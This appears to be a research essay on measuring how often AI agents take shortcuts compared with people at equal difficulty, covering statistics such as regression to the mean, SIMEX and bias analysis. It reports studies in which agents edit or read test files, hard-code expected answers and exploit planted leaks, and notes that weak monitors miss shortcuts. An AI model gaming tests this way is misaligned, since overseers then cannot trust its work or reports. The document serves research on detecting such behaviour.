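| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 | 1.8 |

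If difficulty had no effect, a rise in all 13 cases would be very unlikely. But these results are weaker evidence than 13 independent ones would be, because all the models attempted the same kinds of task, and a peculiarity of the hard variants could shift every result in the same direction.

The choice of unit can also change which agent in the table looks more sensitive to difficulty. R1-Zero's rate rose by more percentage points than V3's, but V3's odds rose by a much larger factor. A logistic model would therefore give V3 the steeper slope, while a user who has to fix the results of the shortcuts would care more about R1-Zero's 8.4-point rise. V3's factor is also very uncertain, because the 95% interval for its standard rate runs from 0.1% to 2.6%.

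Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Shortcut rates rose sharply at five steps, the shortest chain that includes a step whose result agents couldn't check for themselves. Doubt about whether honest work has succeeded may therefore encourage shortcuts, separately from the actual chance of success.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how shortcuts emerge during training, reports a contrary result. Its small models took fewer shortcuts on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems. On LeetCode, shortcuts made up at most 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The paper attributes this to shortcuts being harder to carry out on the harder problems. If so, the two sets of problems differed in how hard they were to cheat on as well as how hard they were to solve, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

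*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data instead. Seven agents built statistical models from tables with 50 numeric columns and tried to get the best score on a public test set. Each table contained a planted pattern that raised the public score but was useless on new data. The shortcut rate was 70.7% for tables of 100 rows, 52.7% for 10,000 and 47.9% for 100,000.

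More data probably made the honest work easier. With 100 rows, the agents had only 80 to learn from, which is very few for 50 columns. If so, the falling rate fits the other results, in which agents took fewer shortcuts on easier work. But one of the three tasks was an exception. Many of its rows came from the same source, such as one user, and agents could look up a source's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. Prasad and colleagues suggest that agents kept using this shortcut because it was still the easiest way to get a high score, but they didn't test that explanation. The tasks also had no pass mark, so an agent's chance of succeeding honestly is undefined unless someone chooses one.

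*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems along with test files they could read and edit. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems took fewer shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues warn that this may not mean better behaviour, because these models may instead take shortcuts on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

The invented agents' curve shows how that could happen. Suppose a benchmark task has a difficulty of 1, and agents improve from an ability of 0 to 3. The task's relative difficulty falls from +1 to −2, and the shortcut rate falls from 27% to 3%, although the curve is the same. If users then give the better agents tasks with a difficulty of 4, the rate goes back to 27%.

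Tasks that nobody can pass honestly have no position on the difficulty scale, and agents' behaviour on them varies widely. In nine of the *EvilGenie* problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote expected answers directly into its code on 4 of these 9 problems, compared with 1 of the other 145.

*BAITBENCH* has a task in which the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% accuracy. The shortcut rate on that task was only 16.3%, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% on the other two. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the judges didn't count reading the test labels as a shortcut if the final solution didn't use them. Another possible reason is that nothing marked a result near 50% as a failure, whereas the Codex agent could see the tests fail.

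### A state that builds up during the run

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs inside the agent that a task was going badly. They had three models write short stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. Some jobs went well and others badly, but nobody in the stories cheated. They call the difference between a model's average internal activity on the two kinds of story the "task badness" direction.

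They then followed this measure while Qwen3.6-27B worked on an impossible coding task. In runs that ended in cheating, the measure rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activity's overall size during the ten turns before the agent first edited the tests. In other runs it rose by 0.2 percentage points. Subtracting some of the direction from the activity cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, and adding some raised cheating on another task from 41% to 87%. These changes to the activity were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

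Of the runs without cheating, 73% reached the level at which other runs cheated, so a high level doesn't mean that an agent will cheat. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was as high in honest failures as in runs with shortcuts. It seems to track failure in both models, but its rise helps to predict cheating only in Qwen. Most of the evidence comes from impossible tasks, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had only five Qwen runs with shortcuts on a solvable one.

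If pressure does build with each failure, a fair comparison requires people and agents to have a similar number of tries. Suppose a worker has a 5% chance of taking a shortcut after each failed submission. The chance that the worker has taken a shortcut by then is 5% after one failure and about 40% after ten. An agent with ten submissions could therefore look far worse than a person with one, even if both had the same chance of succeeding honestly and reacted to failure in the same way.

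### People who fall short

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues drew on an experiment in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004). In each of seven one-minute rounds, 154 students made as many words as they could from seven letters. Some students had a goal of nine words per round, some had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it, and the rest only had to do their best. Everyone then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, apparently anonymously, which rounds they had made nine words in. One extra round used letters unique to each student, so the researchers could match the reports to the workbooks.

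Students given a goal overstated their results in 11% of the rounds where they fell short, compared with 3% for students told to do their best. Among students with a goal, the rate was 13% when money was at stake and 8% when it wasn't, so a goal increased lying even without a reward.

The goal was the 90th percentile of a pilot group's performance. If the students were similar to that group, they had about a 10% chance of reaching it without cheating in a given round, which is a relative difficulty of +2.2 logits. Everyone had the same letters and time limit, so the experiment shows the effect of having a goal at only one level of difficulty.

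Students lied especially often when they had just missed the goal. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is harder to admit. People's shortcut rate might therefore rise with difficulty at first, then fall as near misses become rare. A model with a straight line for each group would not show this curve, but adding a d² term would.

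The experiment also counted lies per missed round, whereas the agent studies mostly count shortcuts per attempt. This choice affects how steeply the shortcut rate rises with difficulty. If people cheat in 11% of the attempts they would otherwise fail, the rate per attempt is 2.2% when the chance of succeeding honestly is 80%, 5.5% when it is 50% and 8.8% when it is 20%. The rate per attempt quadruples even though people are equally likely to cheat when facing failure at each difficulty.

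In the invented data, counting shortcuts per failure instead of per attempt reverses the trend for people. If every shortcut replaced a failure, people's rate per failure would fall from 56% at an honest chance of 80% to 23% at 20%, while the agents' rate would rise from 24% to 41%. A researcher can't make this conversion for agents that also take shortcuts on tasks they would have passed. The rate per attempt is the safer main result because it doesn't depend on assuming that shortcuts replace only failures.

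A later experiment varied how hard people thought a test was. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset of the effect of difficulty messaging on academic cheating*, gave the same maths test to 201 Chinese eighth-graders and later let them mark their own papers. Pupils could cheat by changing their answers or reporting a higher score:

| What the researchers told the class | Average real score | Pupils who cheated |
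|---|---|---|
| Grade level | 46.1 | 40.9% |
| Easy | 45.4 | 62.1% |
| Hard | 46.8 | 58.0% |

Students cheated more when the test was labeled "easy" or "hard" than when it was labeled "grade level". Perhaps a low score on an "easy" test is embarrassing, while a "hard" test makes people expect to fail. The researchers assigned labels to whole classes, with only two classes per label, so differences between classes may account for some of the gap.

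The same data allow a rough check on the effect of real difficulty, because a test is harder for a weaker pupil. If difficulty drives cheating, pupils with lower real scores should have cheated more. The correlations between real score and cheating were −0.15, −0.10 and +0.17 under the three labels, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish any of them from zero.

Other research on ability is just as mixed. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* cites some studies in which less able people cheated more, including schoolchildren and Israeli soldiers reporting die rolls, and others in which more able people cheated more, including on a trivia quiz and a university exam. Difficulty can't explain the soldiers' result, since rolling a die is equally hard for everyone. Ability seems to go along with other traits that affect honesty, so a study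 of people should vary the tasks rather than rely on differences between people.

Researchers can set difficulty relative to the person even with young children. The tests in *Dataset of cheating in childhood* came in three versions for different ages, with practice rounds that the children could manage and a final round that was nearly impossible for all of them. A study of shortcuts could add versions between these extremes. None of these experiments varied the actual difficulty of the work while holding everything else constant, so they provide no estimate of γ, the slope for people. Without γ, δ is also unknown, no matter how many agents researchers test.

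### Whether to adjust for difficulty

An employer might object that comparing people and agents at equal difficulty hides a real difference between them. If agents take more shortcuts because they find more of the firm's work hard, the firm still ends up with those shortcuts, so difficulty is part of what makes agents risky.

The objection holds for only one of the two reasons that relative difficulty can be higher for agents: they may get harder tasks (a higher b), or they may be less able to do the same ones (a lower θ). If a manager gives all the hard jobs to agents, the extra shortcuts partly reflect the manager's decision, so the comparison should adjust for task difficulty. But if both groups do the same jobs and agents find them harder, the extra difficulty comes from using agents, and it is a *mediator*, a link between cause and effect. Adjusting for it removes part of the effect,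 which is a mistake if the aim is to measure the whole effect.

Suppose people and agents do the same work at a firm. People find 70% of the tasks easy, with an 88% honest chance, and 30% hard, with a 12% chance. Agents find 40% easy and 60% hard. With the rates from the invented data, the overall shortcut rates are:

| | With people's mix of difficulty | With agents' mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
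| People's behaviour | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Agents' behaviour | 15.6% | 28.2% |

The raw shortcut rates are 13.0% for people and 28.2% for agents, a gap of 15.2 percentage points. How much of this gap difficulty seems to explain depends on the starting point. Giving agents the people's mix of task difficulties lowers the agents' rate by 12.6 points, which is most of the gap, but giving people the agents' harder mix raises the people's rate by only 3.0 points. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the shortcut rate rises much more steeply with difficulty for agents than for people. A large part of the gap therefore arises only when the harder mix and the steeper rise are combined. When the slopes differ this much, reporting the rates themselves is less misleading than splitting the gap into shares.

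An employer can use raw rates to estimate how many shortcuts to expect if agents do the work, but only if the tasks are a fair sample of that work. A benchmark's designers choose its mix of easy and hard tasks, so its raw rate may not apply to any workplace.

Shortcut rates at equal difficulty measure behaviour, and they are more useful than raw rates for predicting what will happen when the work or the agents change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks but had a shortcut rate of 1.8% on the hard ones, which an employer relying on the raw rate from the standard tasks would not have expected. Predictions from rates at equal difficulty assume that the curve relating shortcut rate to difficulty stays the same from one generation of agents to the next.

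Reporting only the raw gap or only the difficulty-adjusted gap invites misuse. A vendor could claim that its agents are no worse than people "after adjusting for difficulty" while customers get twice as many shortcuts from the agents as from people. A critic could cite the raw gap as proof of the agents' bad character when the gap exists only because the agents had harder work.

Whichever rate researchers report, they should adjust it only for conditions that were in place before the attempt began. The number of failures during a run and measures such as task badness depend partly on how the worker went about the task, so adjusting for them could remove some of the behaviour under study. Errors in the estimated honest chance can also distort the adjusted rates.

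An auditor at the invented firm could report that agents took shortcuts in 28% of attempts and people in 13%. The auditor could then add the predicted shortcut rates at 80%, 50% and 20% chances of honest success, and the number of attempts near each level. The firm might stop using agents if it saw only the raw rates. The added figures would give it reason to assign agents only the tasks that are easy for them, where they take shortcuts in 3% of attempts, compared with 10% for people on tasks that are equally easy for people.

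## How measurement error distorts the comparison

Comparing shortcut rates at equal difficulty requires accurate estimates of how hard each task was for each worker. Random errors in those estimates make some tasks look too hard and others too easy. When agents' tasks are harder for them than people's tasks are for people, these errors alone can make agents look less honest than people who behave the same way.

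### The size of the error

The error factors that METR gives in its March note, about 3 for single baselines and 4 for researchers' estimates, correspond to standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05 on the natural-log scale. METR measured the error in baselines by comparing people who had completed the same task, and the error in estimates by comparing them with baselines that came later. Multiplying the standard deviations by a slope of 0.86 gives the error in a task's relative difficulty for an agent:

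| Source of the human time | Error (log scale) | Error (logits) | 95% range for a task with a predicted 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.78 | 0.67 | 21–79% |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 0.47 | 28–72% |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 0.34 | 34–66% |
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 0.90 | 15–85% |

Averaging four baselines for a task halves the error of relying on one, but many tasks have no baseline. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

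The same error matters more for people working under a time limit than for the agent. Suppose a task's recorded time equals the limit, which implies a 50% chance of finishing. If the only baseliner was one standard deviation slower than typical, the recorded time is 2.2 times the true time, and the real chance of finishing is 84%. The recorded difficulty is then wrong by 1.7 logits for people, compared with 0.67 for the agent.

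Extra baselines also don't reduce the variation in difficulty for agents among tasks that take people equally long. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 logits, as in the earlier example, going from one baseline to four reduces the total error only from 2.1 logits to 2.0, so the money is much better spent on running the agent on the task.

The harm an error does depends on its size relative to the real differences between tasks, which *reliability* measures. If task times range from seconds to days, with a standard deviation of 3 on the log scale, a single baseline has a reliability of 3² ÷ (3² + 0.78²) = 0.94. If a study uses only tasks of one to eight hours, spread evenly on the log scale, the standard deviation of the true values is 0.6. A single baseline then has a reliability of 0.37, and four baselines have a reliability of 0.70. A rating system can therefore work well across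 METR's whole collection but badly within the narrow range that a study of professional work is likely to use.

### Why pairs that look equal are not

Suppose the true relative difficulty of the tasks averages −1 for people and +1 for agents, and the measurements have a reliability of 0.6 in both groups. A researcher pairs human and agent attempts that both have a recorded difficulty of 0. People's tasks are usually easier than 0, so while some of these human attempts really are at 0, more are at easier tasks whose difficulty the researcher overestimated. Agents' tasks are usually harder than 0, so their attempts recorded at 0 are more often at harder tasks whose difficulty the researcher underestimated.

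If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the average true difficulty of such attempts is

$$\text{group average}+\text{reliability}\times(\text{recorded difficulty}-\text{group average})$$

- people: −1 + 0.6 × (0 + 1) = −0.4
- agents: 1 + 0.6 × (0 − 1) = +0.4

The researcher thinks that everyone in these pairs has a 50% chance of honest success, but the chance is about 60% for people and 40% for agents, a gap of about 0.8 logits. If each extra logit of difficulty raises the log odds of a shortcut by 0.7 in both groups, the agents' odds will be e^(0.7 × 0.8) = 1.75 times the people's odds. If both groups take shortcuts 14% of the time at a true 50% chance, the researcher will see rates of about 11% for people and 18% for agents, even though both groups behave the same way at any given chance of success.

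This is *regression to the mean*. When a measurement is extreme, the true value is usually closer to the group's average. The spurious gap in difficulty equals the distance between the group averages (2 logits) times the share of the variation that is error (0.4), and it is the same wherever on the scale the researcher matches. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the biased estimate but wouldn't shrink the gap.

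The bias can also hide a real difference. If agents' odds of taking a shortcut were 43% lower than people's at equal difficulty, the two groups would look identical in these pairs. If people had the harder tasks, the bias would instead make people look worse than they are.

Thorndike (1942) was already reminding educational researchers that matching groups from different populations produces spurious differences. In *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, Eriksson and Häggström (2014) simulated 1,000 studies, each with 105 children who took the same test twice and whose ability never changed. They asked whether a trait linked to ability predicted improvement among children with equal first scores. The estimated effect was positive in more than 98% of the simulations. On average it was half as large as the link between the trait and ability, because half of the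 variation in first scores was error. When they reanalysed a published study of arithmetic learning, they found that this bias could explain the entire reported effect.

Not every error causes regression to the mean. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, distinguishes two kinds of error in human times. With *classical* error, the recorded time is the true time plus noise, as when a baseliner happens to be slow, while with *Berkson* error, the true time is the recorded time plus noise. METR's rating of eight hours for all seven RE-Bench tasks probably has some Berkson error. If the true times scatter around eight hours, the rating is right on average. Pairs matched on such ratings are then equally difficult on average, though the two members of a pair can still differ greatly in difficulty.

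### When one group is harder to measure

Agents can repeat a task and people can't, so measurements of difficulty will usually be less reliable for people. Suppose the reliability is 0.5 for people and 0.9 for agents, with the same group averages as before. At a recorded difficulty of 0, the true averages are −0.5 and +0.1, and agents show 1.52 times the people's odds. The spurious gap now also depends on where the researcher matches:

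| Recorded difficulty | True average, people | True average, agents | Agents' odds ÷ people's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 0.87 |
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 1.52 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1.9 | 2.66 |

Agents seem slightly more honest than people on easy tasks and much less honest on hard ones. In the logistic model with two slopes, the slope would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for people and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for agents. The researcher would conclude that agents react more strongly to difficulty, when the slopes differ only because the researcher measured difficulty less well for people.

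This is a serious problem because a steeper slope for agents would be one of the most interesting results of such a study. A researcher who finds one should first check whether the difference in reliability could have caused it.

### Errors that move a whole group

Other errors shift all of a group's difficulties in the same direction. The table shows what each would do on its own to pairs with a recorded difficulty of 0, again with identical behaviour:

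| Error | True difficulty, people | True difficulty, agents | Agents' odds ÷ people's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty anchors make agents' tasks look 0.4 logits too easy | 0 | +0.4 | 1.3 |
| Faulty anchors make agents' tasks look 0.4 logits too hard | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Baseliners take twice as long as the people in the study | −1.5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Baseliners take half as long as the people in the study | +1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

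Adding tasks doesn't reduce any of these errors. An alignment error affects only studies that match through a common scale, because studies that use separate honest success rates for each group don't need such a scale.

The last two rows show the worst case, in which people fail only by running out of time. But a twofold difference in speed is small compared with the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers, and METR says its task durations probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

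Motivation can matter as much as speed. The online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses METR's baselines to find the task length at which people overtake Claude Opus 4.5, and its headline figure is over 800,000 years. According to the post's sensitivity analysis, that figure would drop to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as the baseliners on the longest tasks. When the human and AI curves run close together, a small change in the human curve moves their crossing point a long way. Any method that matches people and agents at that point is likely to be unstable in the same way.

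### Missed shortcuts

Undetected shortcuts can cause two errors at once. They count as honest successes in the runs that measure difficulty, so the task looks easier for the agent than it is. They also make the agent look more honest in the runs that measure shortcuts.

Take the agent from the earlier example, which honestly solves a task 30% of the time and takes a shortcut in 35% of runs. A monitor that catches 60% of shortcuts would put its honest chance at 44% and its shortcut rate at 21%. Suppose people behave just like the agent, so they take shortcuts 35% of the time when their honest chance is 30%, and 26% of the time when it is 44%. Suppose also that the checks on people miss nothing. The result then depends on where the researcher relies on the weak monitor:

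| Runs with the weak monitor | Agent's recorded shortcut rate | Rate of the matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 21% | 26% |
| Only the runs that measure difficulty | 35% | 26% |
| Only the runs that measure shortcuts | 21% | 35% |

If researchers review the shortcut runs carefully but only skim the "honest" ones, the agent will look worse than people. Closing the flaw for the honest runs prevents that error, but if researchers use the same weak monitor on the remaining runs, the agent will look far better than people. The checks need to be equally thorough for both sets of runs and for both people and agents, since a screen recording and an agent's log reveal different things.

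### Tasks an agent always or never solves

A less obvious bias arises because agents tend to either pass a given task almost every time or fail it almost every time. A group of tasks with a predicted 50% chance of success may therefore be a mix of tasks that the agent solves 95% of the time and tasks that it solves 5% of the time.

With a shortcut rate of 14% at a true 50% chance and a slope of 0.7, the agent would take shortcuts on 2% of the first kind of task and 56% of the second. That averages about 29%, twice the rate of people who really have a 50% chance, even though the average difficulty in logits is the same. The hard tasks add far more shortcuts than the easy ones remove. (If shortcuts were so common that the rate was well above 50%, the spread would lower the average instead.)

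A task's difficulty is hard to estimate when an agent always passes or always fails it. Discarding the tasks it always fails, however, tends to make agents look more honest than they are, because those are the tasks on which a shortcut is most tempting. Filtering by results can distort other estimates too. Zhao used simulations to study a statistic that describes how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Dropping the tasks that all or none of the other models solved biased the statistic upwards by 0.15 to 0.32, compared with an error of at most about 0.02 when all the tasks were kept. It is better to keep the tasks and estimate the agent's chance of success on each from separate honest runs. The researcher can then compare an agent that has a 5% chance of success on a task with people who have about the same chance.

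### Measuring better and checking the match

Collecting more baselines per task makes the human times less noisy. For tasks of one to eight hours, going from one baseline to four raises the reliability from 0.37 to 0.70. When the group averages are 2 logits apart, this lowers the spurious odds ratio from 2.4 to 1.5. That is a large improvement, but the baselines cost four times as much and agents still look much worse than people.

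Removing the difference between the group averages takes less effort. If the researcher assigns tasks so that the average relative difficulty is the same for people and agents, and the reliability is also the same, there is no regression effect in either direction. This works even when measurements of single tasks are noisy, because random errors largely cancel in an average. With independent errors of 0.67 logits per task, the average of a hundred tasks is accurate to within about 0.13 logits 95% of the time. The researcher still has to rule out errors that shift a whole group's measurements.

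To check whether the matching worked, the researcher can match attempts on one set of honest results, then compare the same pairs on a second, independent set. In the main example, both groups would be at 0 on the first set, but on the second people would average −0.4 and agents +0.4, because the luck that affected the first set doesn't carry over. Eriksson and Häggström recommend a similar check for studies of learning, with two tests given before any teaching. A sound analysis should show no effect between the two tests.

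An agent could do eight runs for matching and eight for checking. With people, each purpose requires a separate group, because nobody can attempt the same task afresh a second time. The check works only if the errors in the two sets of results are independent. If both groups of people are unusually slow, or the same monitor misses the same shortcut in both sets of runs, the results will agree even though they are wrong.

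### Correcting each group towards its own average

*Regression calibration* replaces each recorded difficulty with the average true difficulty of attempts like it, using the formula above. In the main example, a recorded difficulty of +0.67 becomes 0 for a person, and −0.67 becomes 0 for an agent. Correctly matched attempts therefore have recorded difficulties 1.3 logits apart.

The researcher has to use one average for people and another for agents. If the correction formula pulls everyone towards a single overall average, two attempts with the same recorded difficulty get the same corrected difficulty, so wrongly matched attempts stay matched. Item response software that assumes one bell curve for all workers can make this mistake without the researcher noticing.

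Lockwood and McCaffrey (2016), in *Matching and Weighting With Functions of Error-Prone Covariates for Causal Inference*, prove a general version of this result. In common situations, including item response models, no single function of the measurements is suitable for matching if researchers apply it to everyone, though in some cases a different function for each group works. The result also covers methods that weight attempts instead of pairing them. McCaffrey, Lockwood and Setodji (2011), in *Inverse Probability Weighting with Error Prone Covariates*, note that the underlying problem is common in education, where studies of teaching programmes almost always adjust for test scores.

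Lockwood and McCaffrey also show that adding noise to some of the measurements can improve a match. The example with unequal reliabilities suggests why. If true difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 logit in both groups, then after calibration the true values still scatter around the corrected ones by 0.71 logits for people but only 0.32 for agents. Since shortcut rates rise faster on hard tasks than they fall on easy ones, the wider scatter raises people's average rate more than agents'. Adding noise to the agents' measurements until their reliability is also 0.5, then recalibrating, gives both groups the same scatter. However, this degrades good data, and a model that accounts for the scatter directly would waste less of it.

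Regression calibration requires the researcher to know how large the errors are. *Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error* lists three sources of this information: a smaller sample with accurate measurements, an earlier study of the same variables, or repeated measurements. METR's 0.78 comes from repeated measurements of its own contractors, so it may be wrong for a firm's employees. The calibration also assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to whether the worker takes a shortcut, which isn't true of missed shortcuts.

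### SIMEX

Another correction is SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), in which the researcher repeats the analysis several times, adding a different amount of noise to the measurements each time. The researcher then fits a curve showing how the result changes as noise increases, and extends it back to estimate the result without measurement error.

METR used SIMEX on its human times. It added noise with a log standard deviation of 0.78 divided by the square root of the number of baselines, or 1.05 for estimated times, and scaled this up and down. It left the shortest tasks unchanged. For each amount of noise, it created 200 altered data sets and calculated the agents' time horizons. These are the corrected horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, with the change from the uncorrected values:

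| Curve fitted to the agent's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) |
| Same, but with some failures even on trivial tasks | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) |
| One slope for all agents | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) |
| Weibull survival curve | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) |

The correction lowers the 50% horizon because the tasks with the longest recorded times are often shorter than recorded, which is regression to the mean again. Without the correction, an agent that solves these tasks gets credit for solving longer tasks than it did. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for agents before Claude Opus 4.5 because their horizons were much shorter than the longest tasks.

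For a task whose human time is accurate, lowering the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes raises the relative difficulty by 0.86 × ln(12/7.63) = 0.39 logits. A researcher who matched Claude Opus 4.6 with people using the uncorrected horizon would overstate its odds of taking a shortcut by about 30%. Estimating the horizon with one slope for all agents would avoid most of this error, because that estimate barely changes when METR corrects for noise.

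These corrections are rough. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the leading agents. As a simpler check, it capped all human times at eight hours, which lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

SIMEX also depends on the kind of error. Zhao shows that adding noise changes the result even when the existing error is Berkson error, so the change does not prove that a correction is needed. In an example with errors as large as METR's figures for single baselines and estimates, SIMEX over-corrected Zhao's statistic by 5.5% and 9.9%.

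Lenis, Ebnesajjad and Stuart (2016) note in *A doubly robust estimator for the average treatment effect* that earlier research on using SIMEX to estimate causal effects covered only classical errors that have the same spread for everyone and are unrelated to the outcome. METR's version allows the spread to vary between tasks. But simulated noise cannot reproduce a missed shortcut, which changes both the difficulty estimate and the shortcut count together.

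### One model for difficulty and shortcuts

The corrections so far estimate difficulty first and then treat it as known. A researcher can instead fit everything at once, with the true relative difficulty d as an unknown quantity in two linked equations:

$$P(\text{honest success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{d}},\qquad \ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha+\beta G+\gamma d+\delta Gd$$

The honest runs and human times show which values of d are plausible for each attempt, and the second equation relates those values to the chance s of a shortcut. If an agent has failed all eight honest runs, d could be anywhere from moderately to extremely high, and the margins of error for β and δ will include that uncertainty.

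Nguyen and Fithian have built much of the first half. They treat difficulty as unknown and let each agent's chance of solving each task vary around the predicted value. This variation allows for tasks an agent always or never solves, and keeps eight nearly identical runs from counting as eight separate pieces of evidence. A study of shortcuts would need to add people, the second equation, and a separate average and spread of d for each group.

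The main risk is circularity, because in a joint model the shortcuts also affect the estimates of difficulty. If an agent constantly cheats on a task, the task's estimated difficulty d may rise, and the higher d then partly accounts for the cheating. The researcher should compare the difficulties with those from a model that uses only honest attempts. If they differ much for tasks with many honest runs, the second equation probably has the wrong functional form.

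### How bad would the error have to be?

Researchers who don't know the reliability can calculate how low it would have to be to explain their result. Epidemiologists call this *quantitative bias analysis*, and *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* derives the formulas for a confounder that researchers have put in the wrong category. For the simple case here, with one slope and equal reliability in both groups, random error would explain the whole gap at a reliability of

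$$r=\frac{g\Delta}{g\Delta+\ln(\text{OR})}$$

Here g is the slope of the log odds of a shortcut against recorded difficulty, Δ is the difference between the groups' average recorded difficulties, and OR is the adjusted odds ratio between agents and people. Suppose g is 0.42 and Δ is 2. Measurement error alone would produce an odds ratio of 1.3 if reliability were 0.76, so it could easily explain that ratio in a study of one- to eight-hour tasks, where even four baselines reach a reliability of only 0.70. To produce an odds ratio of 3, reliability would have to be 0.43. It could be that low with single baselines but not with four, so a researcher with four baselines could say that at least part of the gap is real, unless some other error shifted a whole group.

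A researcher can check those other errors the same way, by repeating the analysis on the assumption that the baseliners were twice as slow as the people in the study, or that the monitor missed 40% of shortcuts, and reporting which assumptions would make the gap disappear.

### Signs of trouble in a published comparison

Readers can spot many of these problems without access to the data. They can first check how far apart the average difficulties of the two groups' tasks were before matching. If the gap is large, the matched pairs probably combine the people's hardest tasks with the agents' easiest ones, where regression to the mean distorts the comparison most. Readers can't check this if a study describes only the matched pairs.

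A study should estimate reliability from the same tasks it uses to compare people and agents. If those tasks take two to four hours, a correlation between human time and difficulty across tasks of one second to 30 hours is almost irrelevant. Human times also call for caution if many are round numbers, because they may be estimates rather than measurements.

Researchers can also check whether the result holds when they use only their best measurements. Zhao did this when testing whether an agent's risk of failure rises as a task goes on. The data pointed to a rising risk for nine of ten leading agents across all the tasks in METR's newer collection, but for none of them when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Zhao suggests that either errors in the times or a different mix of tasks could explain the difference. If a gap in shortcut rates shrinks steadily as the measurements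 get better, much of the gap was probably due to measurement error.

The most convincing evidence of whether matched tasks are equally hard is a new set of honest attempts at them. If the agents succeed 40% of the time and similar people 60%, the matched tasks weren't equally hard, even if their recorded difficulties were close.
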